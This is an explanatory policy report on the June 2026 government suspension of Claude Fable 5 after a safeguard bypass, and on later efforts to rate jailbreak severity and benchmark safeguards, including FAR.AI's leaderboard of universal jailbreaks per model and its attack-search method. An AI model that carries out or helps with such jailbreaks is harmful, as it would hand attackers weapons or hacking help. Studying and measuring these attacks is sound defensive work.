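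Regulation can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion and 20% for one with sales of $50 million. California reduces this problem by applying its frontier law mainly to large developers. Secrecy makes the problem worse because outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished rule favours the largest companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller developers were unhappy in August 2026 that the federal government was keeping its AI rulebook private.

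A warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it, so it helps to ask who else has checked the evidence. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, documented the Hugging Face incident, so the case doesn't depend on OpenAI's word. Suspicion of self-interest is harder to dismiss for biological weapons, because Anthropic kept secret the attack details behind its case for Claude Opus 4's safeguards.

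Self-interest may also explain why developers ask for regulation while weakening their own frameworks. A company can fall far behind its competitors by keeping a promise that binds only itself, but it loses little ground under a rule that binds them all. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and by July it was calling for common standards.

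## Claude Fable 5: a model withdrawn without an agreed standard (June 2026)

In June 2026, the American government forced Anthropic to take its best public model, Claude Fable 5, offline. The model had been out for two days when officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of its safeguards. Neither Anthropic nor the government had a standard for deciding whether such a flaw made a model too dangerous to sell. Anthropic called for common standards a few weeks later, in July.

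### From a restricted model to a public one

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let attackers into a system. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers acquired similar tools.

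In the weeks before the announcement, the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

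Glasswing relied mainly on access limits, so its safety depended on which organisations had access. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the access list damaged trust between Anthropic and the security agencies. The administration approved 111 new organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

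On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary scheme for the government to examine powerful models before release. A week later Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and Fable 5 went to everyone else with those safeguards in place.

### The safety margin

Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training a rival on its answers. When they flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user gets a notice. A programmer whose request is wrongly flagged still gets help, so a false positive does less harm than it would if the request were refused.

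Anthropic used this to make the classifiers unusually strict. It deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, and calls this extra blocking a "safety margin".

A simplified example shows why the margin helps. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 (clearly harmless) to 100 (clearly harmful), and the developer wants to stop everything above 70. An attacker finds a disguise that lowers any score by 30 points. If the classifier blocks only scores above 70, a dangerous request that should score 90 now scores 60 and gets through. If it blocks everything above 40, that request is still blocked. A request that should score 60 would now score 30 and get through, but it was probably harmless. A disguise that lowered scores by 60 points would get the dangerous request past either threshold.

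Because of the margin, the safeguards also trigger on some harmless questions. Anthropic reported at launch that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate could be much higher for some users. If the true figure were 4% and every case came from the one user in 20 who works in security or biology, those users would be interrupted in 80% of their sessions. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that security workers joked on launch day that they couldn't get the model to do basic defensive work.

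The test results before release were good. Participants in an outside bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Another outside tester sent harmful requests in single messages, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. The least reassuring result was that Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing, since a determined attacker would have more time.

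Anthropic said it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers before they did much harm. It also began keeping business customers' data from these models for 30 days so that staff could look for attacks spread over many requests.

### The export-control directive

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, reported its researchers' jailbreak to the company. Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about another matter. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's leading models.

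The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. At 5:21 that afternoon, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived, requiring Anthropic to get government approval before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. Under American export law, giving a foreigner inside the country access to controlled technology counts as exporting it, so the order covered some of Anthropic's employees. Since the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it disabled both models for everyone by 10 p.m.

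The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known time the US has used export controls against a particular frontier model. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised two earlier presidents, believes officials wanted to stop Americans from using the model as well. He says in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* that export controls were merely the legal tool available.

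A rule based on nationality was a poor fit for the danger, because it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while shutting out a Canadian hospital's security team. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems. Courts have also treated published code as protected speech.

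Ten days earlier, the executive order had stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing. But the clause applied only to that section, and Lutnick used separate export powers. A developer could therefore comply fully with the voluntary scheme and still need permission to sell its model.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Both sides accepted that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. They disagreed about what to compare these results with.

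Anthropic tested whether people could already do the same with other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tried on the exploit, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. By this measure, an attacker gained nothing. If the classifier had worked as intended, the request would have gone to Opus 4.8, which could also find the vulnerabilities.

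Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities but didn't publish a technical case. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the concern. But there is a reasonable argument for the officials' view. Anthropic had told the public that models of this class were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, and researchers got past those safeguards within days. The flaws the researchers happened to find show only the minimum the technique could do, and someone else might have used it for something worse.

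Whether that was likely depends on how far into the safety margin the technique reached, which testers could find out by trying it on plainly dangerous tasks. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. It also reports that government testers at CAISI later examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. This evidence would have been more useful before the directive, but nobody could have gathered it in 90 minutes.

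Officials could answer that a suspension is reversible and a successful attack on the banks may not be. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it gave Claude Opus 4 extra protections without proof that the model needed them. The reasoning is weaker for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because withdrawing them also took tools away from defenders. Mozilla, for example, had used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that it then fixed in a single version of Firefox.

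Many security experts thought the government had misjudged the evidence. Katie Moussouris, who has advised on international export rules for hacking tools, read a copy of the research that Anthropic gave her and concluded that it showed the everyday defensive work of finding, fixing and testing. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an open letter against the restrictions and that nearly 150 security leaders signed it. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so. This helped Anthropic's case against the order but contradicted its claim that Mythos 5 was better at these tasks than any other model.

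Others took the government's concern more seriously. A security specialist named Krell said in ClearanceJobs' *AI Developer Anthropic Disabled Its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Platforms* (2026) that using the legal category for weapons and nuclear technology showed that officials saw "real strategic impact" in the model. That is evidence of what officials believed, but it doesn't show they were right about this jailbreak. An Economist editorial, which Mint reprinted, found it understandable that the administration wanted to act before a catastrophe but called its efforts "a mess". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepted that export restrictions on frontier models might sometimes be justified if they followed clear and consistent rules.

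Warner also asked whether hostility to Anthropic had influenced the decision. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and Anthropic was already suing over the label. The Economist thought that fears of a grudge eased once the administration restricted an OpenAI model too. But without a published standard, outsiders had no rule for checking whether officials were treating the two companies alike.

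Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set out in law, with clear criteria and technical evidence. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export attorney's analysis from Centre Law Group, likewise concludes that both sides accepted the power to restrict dangerous exports but differed over how serious a flaw must be to justify a restriction and how the government should decide.

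### What changed before the model came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many experts say no developer knows how to build such safeguards, so the demand would have kept every frontier model off the market.

The government eased its controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 returned first because officials could decide who used it. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back online worldwide the next day.

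By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that when the technique does get through, the answer may lack the detail an attacker would need. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 69 attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one success, though they would also give Anthropic more chances to detect the attack through monitoring.

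This probably didn't make anyone much safer. A blocked request still goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's tests were right, most of what the new classifier blocks is available to attackers elsewhere, including from Chinese models that anyone can download. The security company Immersive Labs' *Fable 5 is back* (2026) adds that removing one company's model only moves demand to others. The classifier might still have prevented harm if somebody could have developed the technique into a more powerful one. The 99% figure can't show whether it did, because it measures performance against a known attack.

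The drawback was clearer, since Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which are among the most common uses of the model.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It promised to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock and to work with other companies on a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is.

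These promises could reduce risk more than the classifier did, since they would help with attacks that nobody has found yet. But more testing before release would not by itself have prevented the dispute. The government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The dispute arose when a new flaw appeared and nobody had agreed how serious a flaw had to be to justify a recall.

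Both sides also had reasons to settle that had little to do with the jailbreak. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, and investors would not have liked the possibility that officials might switch off its products. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce that left the same models available to much the same users as before. The published evidence suggests that the new classifier helped end the dispute more than it reduced the risk from the jailbreak.

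In September Anthropic eased the restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, and that interventions on medical and biological questions would fall by 85%. This drop may mean that the classifiers have become better at recognising harmless requests, or that the company has accepted a smaller safety margin. Telling which would also require knowing how many harmful requests the new classifiers miss. In October Anthropic added three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks, so the people most hindered by the restrictions could apply to have them loosened.

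### The review scheme under Executive Order 14409

The order was supposed to give companies and officials a more organized way to handle such models. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) tells agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold. The NSA director then decides whether a model exceeds the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next.

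The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public may wait considerably longer. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, the Business Software Alliance, whose members include large AI developers, welcomed the final version as voluntary and gradual.

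Because the benchmark measures hacking, a model with ordinary hacking skills and exceptional knowledge of virology could fall below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that a major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the danger. Gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in government systems would also attract spies and hackers.

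The White House announced in early August that it had finished the framework containing the scheme's detailed terms, but declined to publish it. Officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies on 4 August. People briefed on the meetings described parts of it to Axios' *Scoop*. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Models under review must stay in highly secure environments, with limits on which employees can use them and logs of who uses them. Various officials take part in the review, and no single office is in charge.

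### The case for secrecy and the case against it

There is a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret. Hostile states would learn from published test questions which kinds of attack most worry American agencies. A developer who knew the questions and the threshold could also train a model to score just below it, and so avoid review without making the model safer.

This argument doesn't extend easily to the rest of the framework. The government could explain who conducts a review, what a company must hand over and how trusted partners are chosen without revealing any of the tests, just as exam boards publish the syllabus and the rules for appeals but keep the questions secret. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Asked about this, an official told Axios that the government didn't have to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it wasn't classified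 (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). That explains why the White House was allowed to withhold the framework, but doesn't identify any benefit of doing so.

Secrecy also makes it hard to call the scheme meaningfully voluntary. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that companies that missed the briefing would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by secret, voluntary rules (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In September a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large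 companies gain from having read rules that their smaller competitors haven't.

Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Published criteria wouldn't rule this out, but they would at least give a company that suspected unfair treatment something to cite.

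### Will officials without a standard always refuse?

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, thinks the main problem is that officials don't know what they require. In his late-June Hyperdimensional essay, *What Should Be Done*, he argued that the order had in practice created a licensing system with no requirements a company could meet. He predicted that officials would refuse every request to release a model as capable as Mythos until a safety standard gave them some reason to feel comfortable. His essay carries a note that it doesn't represent the views of OpenAI, which had a model waiting for release at the time.

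Officials' incentives support his argument. The public will blame them if they approve a model and someone uses it to attack a hospital, while the losses from refusing a model fall on thousands of companies and users who may never learn what it could have done for them. A standard makes approval easier to justify, because officials can point to the agreed tests the model passed instead of relying on personal judgement.

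Ball also thought that delay was expensive and that developers learned little from it. Companies recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so if that period lasts four months, a 30-day wait uses up a quarter of it. Developers need to see how real users behave before they can make safeguards less intrusive. Ball doubted that the government could write a good standard soon, since senior officials had little experience with frontier AI and had dismissed a new head of CAISI within days. Still, he considered the underlying security concerns entirely legitimate.

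His prediction soon proved too strong. CNA reported on 30 June that OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and restricted the model to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI launched it publicly on 9 July, after working with the government on the launch. Fable 5 had already returned by then. So officials twice allowed a public release without a published standard.

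A weaker version of Ball's claim still holds. Officials without a standard can approve a release, but only after negotiating with each company, and the next company can learn little from the terms of one deal about what it must do. Even after both releases, no outsider could say what level of jailbreak resistance was enough. The Economist proposed that elected leaders decide how much risk to tolerate and leave technical evaluation to expert bodies, perhaps run by industry under government supervision, as in finance and electric power.

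GPT-5.6's limited release resembled Anthropic's approach to Mythos Preview, except that the government vetted who could use GPT-5.6, whereas Anthropic had initially chosen its partners itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." A government may know better than a company which telecommunications firm has links to a hostile state. But it may also favour its political allies, and a foreign hospital or bank with vulnerable software has little influence over its choices.

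### Why the framework leaves out open models

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and explicitly does not restrict them after release. One practical reason is that the government can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Another is that the strongest open models come from Chinese developers who are unlikely to submit them to the NSA. Many American companies and researchers also depend on open models because they are cheap and easy to adapt.

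But the same facts make a check before release more valuable for American open models. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening and retrain its classifier in two weeks. A developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights can do neither, so any review has to happen before release. Exempting open models does little harm while they are too weak to exceed the threshold. That may not last long, since The Economist put the best Chinese models only months behind the American ones. A threshold based on ability would have exempted the weaker open models but not the stronger ones.

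The exclusion weakens the scheme. Kimi K2.7, for example, could reproduce what the jailbreak had drawn out of Fable 5, as could other models, and it stayed available throughout the suspension. Reviewing closed models can still delay the spread of their most advanced abilities, though the Economist estimates the delay at perhaps a year at most. Defenders with access to the models could use that time to repair software.

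### Where the scheme stands

The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month, the White House announced an accord with six companies that relies on internal controls and outside auditors. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a shift from June's plan for government scrutiny to self-policing. When officials met the companies on 3 December, they set dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The June scheme remains voluntary, and companies outside the briefings still have no official text explaining what a review would require of them.

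## Attempts to score jailbreaks and set a minimum for safeguards

In July 2026 two organisations proposed ways to measure whether an AI model's safeguards are good enough. Anthropic drafted a scale for rating how serious a single jailbreak is, after a dispute over one jailbreak took its model Claude Fable 5 offline. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, counted the jailbreaks it could find in four companies' models, estimated the cost of finding one, and proposed a minimum that every leading model should meet. The two methods can give different results for the same jailbreak, because Anthropic's scale depends on how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, which FAR.AI didn't measure.

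### Anthropic's draft scale

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale covers only cybersecurity and has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. If "several" means four, a level 4 jailbreak is 64 times as serious as a level 1 jailbreak, so a company should fix it first even if it also has dozens of minor ones to fix.

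A jailbreak gets points on four axes. The first is capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output that is expert-level or greatly speeds up experts, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong, since the attacker then needs expertise to pick out what works. Another axis is breadth, the number of targets or kinds of attack the jailbreak works for. A jailbreak that works on only one software flaw gets 0 for breadth.

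The other two axes concern how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. Ease of weaponization depends on how much effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability depends on how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public technique gets the highest score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find can get 0.

The total points determine a provisional level. But if a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the scoring stops at level 0. Without this rule, a well-known and easy jailbreak could reach a higher level through the other three axes even though it gave attackers nothing new.

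Anthropic can then use its judgement to raise the level, but never to lower it. It might raise the level if the jailbreak had revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, had no quick fix, or became more dangerous when combined with other known jailbreaks. A company rating a jailbreak of its own model would usually prefer a low number, and the rule limits its ability to act on that preference. The protection is only partial, because the company also decides how many points to give on each axis.

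Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model and used it to find the flaw in December 2021, when it became public, the jailbreak would have received a more serious rating than it would today, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found the flaw then. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would have a capability gain of zero and be rated level 0.

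The scale would not have settled the June dispute. The jailbreak would have been at level 0 if Anthropic was right about what other public models could do, but someone would first have had to judge whether the technique could unlock anything worse.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. This framework also covers only cybersecurity. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware called it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it.

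The Forum keeps the four factors under slightly different names and rates each from zero to three. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood.

| Factor | Rating of zero | Rating of three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Similar to a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
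| Ease of deployment | Needs steering by a highly skilled person | A novice can run a largely automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The ratings combine into an overall grade from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for that grade, so a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do can't be rated serious just because it is easy to find.

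The capability-gain rating compares the jailbroken model with outside tools at the low end of the scale (zero), but with a model that has no safeguards at the high end (three). This works for a model far ahead of its competitors. But if a model is only slightly better than free alternatives, a complete jailbreak restores all its abilities while adding little to what those alternatives offer, so one rater could give the jailbreak a three and another could give it a one.

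The Forum still expects companies to handle a jailbreak that scores zero, through their usage policies and ordinary security practices. For example, criminals already sell services that knock websites offline, so a jailbreak that gets a model to do this no better than those services would have zero capability gain.

It also advises against relying on the framework yet. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the Forum will test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. These trials matter because a common scale is useful only if different people rate the same jailbreak similarly. If one rater scored every factor one point higher than another did, their totals would differ by four points out of a possible twelve.

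### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI tested whole models instead of rating jailbreaks one at a time. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, that could be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They tested each model with 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by an experienced tester. They used these attacks to try to get answers to harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

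To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests in each of five domains, with radiological and nuclear weapons counted as one. If an attack worked on at least half the requests in a domain, they tried it on 24 new ones. If it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. FAR.AI called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set, or 54 requests, in at least one domain.

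| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

More than three-quarters of the expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. The true counts may be higher because an AI system graded the answers. On a sample of 600 answers that people had also labelled, it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes.

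The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound. When none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, a rule of thumb suggests that fewer than 3 in 1,000 would work. Grok 4.5's rate was 63 in 1,000, at least 21 times as high. But the dollar figures differ about 245-fold, so they presumably also reflect factors such as what each company charges to run its model. By this measure, an expensive model could look safer than a cheap one with equally good safeguards.

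The costs also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. These attacks cost more to run but can be particularly effective against the best-protected models, so a zero in the table means only that this search found nothing. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, a later AI Frontiers article co-written by one of the researchers, reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

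A newer model isn't always better protected. FAR.AI's expert-guided attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 and none against the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

Rohin Shah, who leads safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results were not "a comprehensive assessment of Gemini’s safety and security", because jailbreaks differ in severity. Anthropic credited its own results to sustained investment, and OpenAI and SpaceXAI didn't respond. Shah's objection is fair, because FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were accurate or would help a real attacker. Still, these jailbreaks worked on most of the requests in a domain, so they can't all be minor.

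A jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse. Anthropic counted this in favour of Claude Opus 4's safeguards in 2025, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the effect disappears as models become more capable. If that is right, developers can no longer rely on this effect.

### A minimum based on what competitors already do

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0. Under the standard, developers should use "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards". These should prevent any tested type of attack that is known or easy to find from reliably getting usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI recommends several layers of defence, including filters on requests and answers, and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it replies.

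The standard leaves open how much residual risk is acceptable, which is the hardest question about adequacy, so passing it doesn't show that a model is safe. Failing shows that attackers can break the model with methods that competitors already block, which makes it hard for the developer to claim that better protection is impossible. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models to test most closely.

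But a minimum based on existing practice can't be stricter than the best existing practice, so if no company had a good defence against some attack, this standard wouldn't require one. FAR.AI plans to raise the standard as attacks and defences improve, but this helps only if some developer keeps investing in defences that the standard doesn't yet require.

The standard also has no limit on false positives, so a model that refused every question about biology would pass that part of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that counts both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. Its first version covers harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas where the correct response is a matter of judgement.

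By December, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for developers and governments, had newer results. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures are 2.9% and 6.2%. These gaps are much smaller than those FAR.AI found in July, but the tests are different, so the figures can't show whether Google has caught up.

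In Gray Swan's public contest that November, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 6 tries on the Nvidia model and about 231 on the OpenAI model. Protecting even the most resistant model in the contest therefore depends on someone noticing when a user keeps trying.

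### The baseline keeps rising

Because both severity scales compare a jailbreak with what is already available, ratings will tend to fall as public models improve. A jailbreak rated critical in 2026 could provide zero capability gain in 2028 if free models can do the same things by then. An attacker could still do as much damage, and many more people would have the means to do it.

The scanners that reduced Log4Shell's rating also help defenders find and fix the flaw, but other abilities may spread without helping defenders. If every free model could plan an attack on a hospital's network, a jailbreak that added only this ability would be at level 0, even though hospitals would be in more danger than before.

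A moving baseline suits severity ratings that are used mainly to decide what to fix first, because work on a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new may leave a worse one unfixed. But these ratings don't measure whether AI is becoming safer. A developer could publish a second rating against the tools of a fixed year, much as Anthropic's 2025 policy compared its models with the online resources of 2023. The second rating would show how much total ability had grown.

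A moving baseline also lets one company's weak safeguards lower the ratings of jailbreaks in other companies' models. Tom's Hardware includes models with fewer safeguards among the alternatives that can reduce a jailbreak's capability gain to zero. If an attacker can unlock one company's model for $58, jailbreaking a competitor's equally capable model gives them little extra capability. A careful company would then have less reason to fix its own jailbreaks. There is a similar problem with the clauses that let developers relax their safeguards when a competitor does.

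0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a scale without this problem. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI systems, gives a jailbreak a higher score if it affects more companies and models, and this factor makes up 40% of the weight. The rest depends on how well the technique adapts to other subjects and on the quality of the answers. A widespread jailbreak could still score highly for producing information that anyone can find in a library.

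### Who does the rating

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that people will doubt a scale run by AI companies, just as they doubt software makers' ratings of their own flaws. Its author would prefer the work to be done by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used guidance on software security and is developing its own AI scoring system. The article discloses that its author is a founding member of that project. Other founding members come from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, so moving the work to OWASP would reduce the companies' control without excluding them.

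AI companies have a practical reason to be involved in rating jailbreaks. Rating a jailbreak's capability gain may require comparing the jailbroken model with a version without safeguards, which usually only the developer has. Outsiders can object to a rating if the criteria are published, but they can't fully check it without similar access. Government testers could get that access, and requiring someone other than the developer to confirm high-stakes ratings would answer much of the objection to companies' involvement.

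Outside testers can have commercial ties too. Gray Swan does private work for AI companies, and it developed 12 of its tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control. The partnership evidently didn't lead to a favorable result for Nvidia in the November contest, where its model was the easiest to break.

### A successful bypass is not the same as harm

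A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot can be a disaster in an AI agent that controls a company's servers. Kumari reports that Microsoft thinks people should judge the severity of an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the technique alone. Neither severity scale has a factor for what the jailbroken system is connected to.

A developer can reply that it doesn't know how every customer uses its model, so customers should adjust the rating to their own situation. Software security has worked this way for years, but Resilient Cyber reports that most organisations never made the adjustment. It also reports that researchers found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS ratings, which don't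 reflect whether attackers are using a flaw. Anthropic and the Forum could avoid the same problem by recording which jailbreaks attackers have used and for what purpose.

FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but an attacker needs only one. Almost anyone who can afford to spend $58 on a serious attack can also afford $278, so the difference between these two models matters much less than the difference between both of them and the two that withstood the tests. Even $14,200 would not deter a well-funded criminal gang, though breaking the stronger models could cost far more.

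### Attackers can choose the weakest model

FAR.AI concludes that the security of the whole system greatly depends on the weakest leading model that attackers can reach.

One reply is that a less capable model may be easier to jailbreak but is also less useful, so protecting the most capable models still keeps their newest abilities from attackers for a while. FAR.AI didn't compare how useful the models' answers were, so its results can't show how much this helps. The other reply is that trying one company after another takes time and gives each of them a chance to notice. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes this as a race between the attacker finding a vulnerable model and either giving up or getting caught.

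Both replies are weaker for open-weight models, because no company watches the requests and the attacker can keep trying indefinitely. FAR.AI tested only closed models, but it used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to help build the test. The model drafted many of the harmful requests, and the researchers used its answers to write the lists of harmful content they expected in a successful reply. They didn't verify that those answers would work in practice, but an attacker who wanted answers of about that quality would not have needed to jailbreak Claude or ChatGPT.

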